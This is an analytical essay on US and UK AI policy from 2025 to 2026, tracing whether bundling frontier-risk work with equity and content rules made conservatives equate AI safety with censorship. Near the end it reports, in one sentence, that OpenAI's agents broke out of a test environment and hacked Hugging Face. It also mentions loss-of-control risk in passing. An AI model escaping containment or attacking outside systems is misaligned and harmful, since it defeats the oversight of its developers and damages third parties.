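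The best example of inattention comes from outside Congress. In March 2025 MRC Free Speech America, part of a conservative group that monitors the media, included Biden's order in a list of 57 "censorship initiatives". The entry described OpenAI as an open-source competitor to Google. OpenAI's leading models were closed, and the mistake didn't help the argument, which another secretive company would have suited better. The entry also quoted AISI's goal, "developing and disseminating AI safety practices", but added in the writer's own words that these practices were for restricting the information that AI provided. The writer may have assumed that this was what "AI safety" meant, as many conservatives did by then.

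These explanations don't apply to Young and Thune, who saw the difference and acted on it. They also don't fully explain Cruz's main argument, that companies had invented the danger to protect themselves from competition. He could have made that argument against an order that dealt only with weapons and loss of control. Such an order would have removed the basis for his line about the "speech police", but he would still have thought the dangers were theoretical.

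## What happened when frontier risk was handled on its own

Since January 2025 the American and British governments have dealt with frontier risk largely apart from equity and most content harms. This allows a rough test of whether combining these issues caused conservatives to equate AI safety with censorship. If it did, the accusation should have faded once officials stopped combining weapons tests with work on bias and misinformation. If the accusation was a political tactic, critics should have kept making it against measures that dealt only with weapons, hacking and loss of control.

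Each prediction came partly true. The Trump administration kept testing models for dangerous abilities and later expanded the programme. People who resisted this mostly gave reasons unrelated to censorship. But David Sacks, the investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, was still calling safety advocates censors in March 2026.

Cruz's staff feared that agencies with narrow mandates would expand into matters of speech. Anyone who shares that fear would keep attacking, so continued attacks don't prove bad faith. The reasons critics gave therefore matter as much as whether they objected.

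### Britain's change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute will not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

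Both statements can be true only if the institute had never done much about bias, and ten days later Kyle claimed that it hadn't. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". "Always" was an overstatement, because the institute had once counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the matters relevant to safety. But its published tests with AISI had covered dangerous abilities and safeguards, so Kyle was mostly correcting the description of the institute's work without changing the work itself. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), he told a parliamentary committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

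Kyle kept loss of control within the institute's remit, warning that some risks might come "from the models themselves". He also moved the work on bias instead of cancelling it, and pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a separate government programme. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

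This is the clearest case of separation, but it is weak evidence about American conservatives, most of whom had little reason to follow a British institute. The staff of the House Judiciary Committee were an exception, because they had used a British statement about bias to cast suspicion on AISI. The British government had now disowned work on bias.

### From AISI to CAISI

In early 2025, under the new administration, NIST issued new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with AISI. It dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a copy of a WIRED report. It also dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing where content came from. It asked instead for "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

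The instructions treat "AI safety" and "AI fairness" as the same kind of term, one of the clearest official examples of conflation. They also didn't separate frontier risk from politics. Brian Chau had complained, without evidence, that AISI's tests might have affected the political slant of models, and now the government was openly asking AISI's partners to work on political slant, though from the other side.

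The government kept the tests. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that AISI would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had long used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". He also gave CAISI the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These risks are close to those AISI tested for in 2024, but much narrower than its original mandate.

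Lutnick's complaint is odd if taken literally. Most critics had said that "safety" was a disguise for censorship, but he said the disguise was national security, the part of Biden's policy that was hardest to describe as progressive. He gave no example, and he kept the national security work. Most likely, he wanted a familiar grievance to justify a new name and didn't think hard about which part of the old policy it fitted.

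His list covers covert and malicious behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries, but it doesn't mention American models that escape their developers' control. Cruz had dismissed such dangers in 2024 as "all theoretical", and the word "demonstrable" suggests that Lutnick's department took a similar view. That kind of doubt about frontier risk is unrelated to equity, and separating the subjects didn't remove it.

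### An action plan and an order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 the Trump administration set out its wider policy in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan ordered misinformation, diversity and climate change removed from NIST's risk framework and, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) noted, cited ideological bias as an obstacle to progress.

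But the plan kept much of Biden's policy on frontier risk. It gave CAISI the lead in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including the risk that they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, much as Biden had in section 4 of his order. Trump's officials had separated frontier risk from the rest of Biden's policy roughly as people like Anthony Aguirre and Dean Ball thought it could be.

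The Trump administration also combined frontier risk with concerns about content. Its AI Action Plan asked CAISI, which tested models for help with pathogens, to check whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. Few Americans would object to this test, but it is a small example of a security agency taking an interest in what a model says. Cruz's staff thought the trouble at CISA had started with a similar interest in content.

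Conservative complaints about bias got a separate document, signed on the day the plan came out. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

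Its examples include Gemini's pictures and a model that said a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Sellers can comply partly by disclosing the instructions they give a model, and a company that breaks its contract may have to pay for removing its system. A senior official told reporters that diversity, equity and inclusion were the "main" target, according to FedScoop's *Trump AI action plan details race with China*.

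The order contains nothing about testing models for weapons risk, and it lets agencies make exceptions for national security systems. Trump said in it that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. Even so, the order could influence ordinary chatbots through government purchasing, as section 10 of Biden's could have. (It also calls diversity policy an "existential threat to reliable AI", which stretches the word at least as far as Harris did in London.)

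By the summer of 2025, conservatives in government were handling the two subjects in different documents. This supports the view that officials could see the distinction all along. It also supports the view that bundling the subjects had led conservatives to equate AI safety with censorship, because officials kept the weapons tests once the equity provisions were gone.

When the United States handled frontier risk separately, the Trump administration abolished most of the federal equity work instead of giving it to someone else. Britain had no comparable loss. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation noted that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Labor withdrew their guidance on discrimination by AI. Harris and Nelson could fairly say that they had feared this from a narrow definition of AI safety. But the officials who withdrew the guidance opposed it on principle,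 and would probably have withdrawn it whatever document it was in.

### SB 53 and "Woke AI"

The clearest attack on a narrow measure came in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay that called advanced AI "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied that Anthropic was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was the main cause of a frenzy of state regulation. When the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman defended the company, Sacks wrote that the real issue was its "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states like California. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes the exchange and takes him to mean Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws and its support for California's SB 53.

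SB 53, which became law in September 2025, addresses frontier risk. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The law doesn't require anyone to test for bias or restrict what a chatbot says about politics.

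If Sacks meant "Woke AI" to describe SB 53, the description was false. He has a partial defence, because he wrote "and other AI regulations", and the ban that Anthropic opposed would have stopped state laws on discrimination as well as on catastrophe. Helping to defeat the ban would therefore help preserve Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which conservatives had better reason to call woke. But he accused Anthropic of an agenda to bring in woke AI through California, and the California law it had supported had no such content. SB 1047, an earlier bill that also dealt with catastrophe, had met fierce opposition.

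Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a long public statement that several studies had found the company's models were not "uniquely politically biased", that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's Action Plan, and that it had supported SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the largest developers. The last point answered the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups. The first was about how Claude behaves, which SB 53 doesn't regulate. Amodei evidently thought he needed to defend Claude's politics in an argument about a law on catastrophes, so the accusation was effective whether or not Sacks believed it.

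404 Media sympathized with neither side. It noted that many critics of the AI industry would agree with Sacks that warnings like Clark's are self-serving, but thought the argument would be more convincing from someone who wasn't an investor working for the president.

### A "censorship power play"

Humans First, a group that wants ordinary people to have more control over AI, called itself nonpartisan in early 2026. Its organisers included Amy Kremer, who had co-founded Women for Trump; Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's podcast; a former organiser of climate protests; and a man who had arranged events for Harris's presidential campaign. Its main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from big AI companies and their investors, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

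In March, half an hour after a Humans First meeting began at a Manhattan church, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" in a post that got more than 21 million views. He was sharing *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay by Jordan Schachtel in The Dossier. Schachtel argued that effective altruists had built the group to win over conservatives who would never have listened to them directly. He said two employees of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, had incorporated Humans First without advertising where they worked.

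Schachtel was partly right about the group's origins. An organiser told NBC that the Center for AI Safety had incubated the group and lent it money to start. Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a front ("I have not been head-hunted and stooged"), and the center said that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

The essay is much weaker on censorship. Schachtel says that effective altruists want "content governance" and that their definition of harmful content has always leaned one way. But he doesn't quote any proposal from Humans First to restrict what an AI system may say, and asking politicians to refuse donations doesn't restrict it. His best argument is that "safety" is the most elastic word in Washington, and can mean child protection one moment and the suppression of inconvenient answers the next. Albergotti's sources had made nearly the same complaint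 two years earlier. By 2026 the complaint no longer described federal policy, but Schachtel could still use it against a group that had never set that policy.

Sacks did not always talk about censorship. His better-known statements about safety advocates over these months had several different themes:

| Date | Target | Charge | About speech or political bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Using fear to get rules that suit it | No |
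| October 2025 | Anthropic | Bringing in "Woke AI" through Democratic states | Yes |
| November 2025 | Donors linked to effective altruism | Spending $1 billion to turn the public against AI | No |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Hiring the Biden officials who had tried to centralise AI | No |
| March 2026 | Humans First | A "censorship power play" | Yes |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Wanting companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips | No |

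Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that in November Sacks blamed "propaganda money" from what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI, and cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors talk about. This is a good answer, because a campaign to frighten people about extinction would be unlikely to make them worry about cheating instead.

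Sacks explained himself most fully on his own podcast in late March, as quoted in MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026). He said that his issues with Anthropic "were related to what I have called their regulatory capture strategy", and that the "permissioning regime" it wanted was "excessively heavy-handed". This is an ordinary objection to regulation, and he could have made it to a rule that covered only frontier risks such as chemical weapons.

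Sacks's charges of censorship look more like a way to warn conservatives off. He made the one against Humans First just as the group was recruiting them, and it had little to do with what the group was asking for. But six statements are a small sample, and Sacks may sincerely think that anyone who could license a model would eventually use that power to control the views in its answers.

Other people made the link to censorship even when Sacks didn't. On 1 March, replying to an old clip in which Andreessen described a plan to limit AI to a few companies, Sacks pointed out that some of Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026) reported that Dan Schneider, a vice president of its parent group, said he now understood why the Biden administration had paid for algorithms "eliminating right-leaning media". Neither Sacks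 nor Andreessen had mentioned any such thing. Schneider connected Biden's AI policy with censorship so closely that he treated a complaint about the policy as evidence of censorship.

### The order of June 2026

Whether combining frontier risk with equity and content harms led conservatives to equate AI safety with censorship depends on how they would have reacted to an order about frontier risk alone. In 2026 a Republican president prepared such an order. By then CAISI had extended its testing agreements to more companies, and Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described a White House pivot.

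The draft order would have let companies voluntarily give their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. In May, Trump put off signing it after Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a late push against it, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

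He signed a weaker version on 2 June. Developers may ask the government whether a model reaches a classified level of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency oversees. They may also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any licensing requirement. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation thought the cybersecurity measures might do some good, but noted that the order never mentions civil rights, discrimination or equity.

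The three most powerful opponents resisted a voluntary order that contained nothing about equity. Sacks and Musk had talked about woke AI for years, but Trump publicly cited competition with China. Removing equity seems to have ended the accusation of censorship, but much of the opposition remained. This fits the earlier division between critics like Jon Schweppe, who disliked the politics of Biden's order, and critics like Andreessen, who disliked regulation.

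Some suspicion of government testing remained. The Washington Stand's warning against letting any administration vet models applied to Trump's officials as well as Biden's.

Other conservatives wanted more oversight. In May, more than 60 of Trump's allies wrote to him in favour of testing and approving "potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They called the heads of AI companies "unelected elites" who were experimenting on the public. Two years earlier, Cruz had told his colleagues that an institute was radical, even though it had no power to approve anything.

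Kremer's allies also argued with Sacks about how strictly to regulate models' hacking abilities, and she called the final order a win, according to *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, Raw Story's summary of a Washington Post report. In this dispute, conservatives disagreed with each other about frontier risk itself. By then Humans First, whose organisers had tried hardest to build a broad coalition, had split its left and right wings. The organisers had concluded that the two sides spoke different political languages and that they could persuade conservatives better by talking to them separately. Friendly critics of Biden's approach had recommended roughly the same thing.

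### An accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of Musk's SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on AI. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to review the results, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. None of these steps is about bias or speech, whereas the companies' 2023 promises to Biden listed bias alongside weapons.

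Trump had not embraced regulation. On the same day, he promised that he would never stifle the technology and called the accord "morally binding". Two weeks earlier, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), he had "largely waved aside AI concerns as fearmongering". Andreessen and Cruz had complained of fearmongering in 2023 and 2024, and that complaint had outlasted the one about the "speech police", at least in the president's own remarks.

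In early December the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, gave the accord its first deadlines. The companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December. They also set January dates for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord still carries no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

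Early in 2025 NIST removed "AI safety" from its agreements with scientists, but less than two years later the White House announced that auditors would "monitor model safety". The administration has been more anxious to replace the word "artificial" than to avoid the word "safety". Trump prefers "super intelligence", and CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

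CAISI's staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the center is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Cruz had complained in 2024 that White House political staff were in charge of AISI. Conservatives who feared that politicians would use model testing for their own purposes have more reason to worry about this arrangement than about anything AISI is known to have done under Biden, even if they trust the current administration.

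### What Republicans supported

Republican politicians had started to defend some AI rules well before the White House did. In mid-2025 Cruz backed the ten-year ban on state AI laws in Trump's main budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors and Josh Hawley opposed it. Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn a five-year ban with some exemptions as a compromise, but the deal collapsed after Bannon and others protested to her office. She and Maria Cantwell then moved to strike the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, as Transformer described.

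This was a defeat for the critics of regulation but not a victory for work on frontier risk. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the ban because it would have undone a law to protect children. Governors objected that the ban took away their powers. Some Christians in the movement think that building something greater than the human mind is blasphemous, a reason to fear advanced AI that the Biden administration never gave. The ban's supporters had also bundled separate issues. By putting every kind of state AI law under one prohibition, they gave people who cared only about children a reason to fight alongside people who cared about bias or extinction.

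Polls from the same period suggest that most Republican voters didn't equate AI safety with censorship. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 adults whether the government should keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans and independents said yes. In a June Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

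The Gallup question mentions data security, which is popular with nearly everyone, and leaves "safety" undefined, so we can't tell from it how many Republicans were thinking of bioweapons. Still, 79% would be very surprising if most of them had believed that AI safety was a plan to control what they could read. That belief was probably much more common among activists, investors and officials than among Republican voters in general.

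Neither question covered rules against bias, on which the parties in Congress were much further apart. In December 2025 Yvette Clarke and other Democrats reintroduced an AI Civil Rights Act, which would prohibit systems that have a "disparate impact" on protected groups in important areas of life. Cruz's 2024 amendment would have kept that same idea out of federal guidance.

By late 2026 some Republicans were willing to use the word "safety" themselves. Twenty-six House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November to work on legislation. Seven were Republicans, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, one of its three chairs (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Another chair, the Democrat George Whitesides, described the caucus's concerns as catastrophic misuse, loss of control and national security. The seven were only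 about 3% of House Republicans, but a member who expected conservative voters to read "AI safety" as "censorship" would have had good reason not to join.

Kremer drew the opposite lesson from social media to the one Andreessen and Cruz's staff drew. She told reporters that the "monster of social media" and its lack of regulation had inspired her to act (The New York Times, *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, 2026). In a Washington Times column, Kremer (2026) asked for "commonsense regulations and safeguards" that would put America first. Her influence is uncertain, since a source told Axios that nobody in her group had any access to the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

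### Other explanations for the change

Several other things changed around the time Trump removed the equity provisions, so this evidence is not enough to conclude that removing them led Republicans to accept work on frontier risk.

The most important change was who held power. The people testing models after January 2025 worked for a president whom most conservatives trusted, so conservatives had less reason to fear that the tests would turn into censorship. Trump replaced Biden's officials and equity policies together, and no later event separates the effects of the two changes. A better test would be a Democratic president issuing a narrow order on weapons and loss of control, which none has done.

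The timing is also a reason not to give separation too much credit. The administration had mostly separated the subjects by July 2025, but Sacks made his accusation about woke AI in October and his accusation about censorship the following March, and the White House didn't turn towards safety until the spring of 2026. Axios connected that turn to the arrival of "the most powerful models yet". That July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which the founders of the House caucus cited as an example of the risks that concerned them. If separation had been enough, support should have grown sooner, so frightening events probably did more to increase it.

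Handling frontier risk separately may still have helped when those events came. A Republican alarmed by rogue agents in 2026 could ask for tests without endorsing guidance on equity, and could say that a Republican administration was already running some. In 2023 the same person would have had to defend parts of Biden's order. The Trump allies who wrote in May asked that dangerous models require approval as a matter of "American strength", an argument that would have been awkward to make for a document that also promoted racial equity.

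State laws, however, kept the old argument alive. When Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI regulation in December 2025, he singled out Colorado's discrimination law and warned that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. As long as some states regulate bias and others regulate catastrophic risk, a federal politician who wants to override "state AI laws" can attack all of them by describing the ones conservatives like least. So even after the federal government separated the subjects, the test of separation was incomplete because the states as a group still regulated both.

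The word "safety" also carries meanings from outside AI policy. One reader who commented on Schachtel's essay about Humans First called it "a word those of us in the firearms world have learned to distrust", because they thought it was a disguise for gun control.
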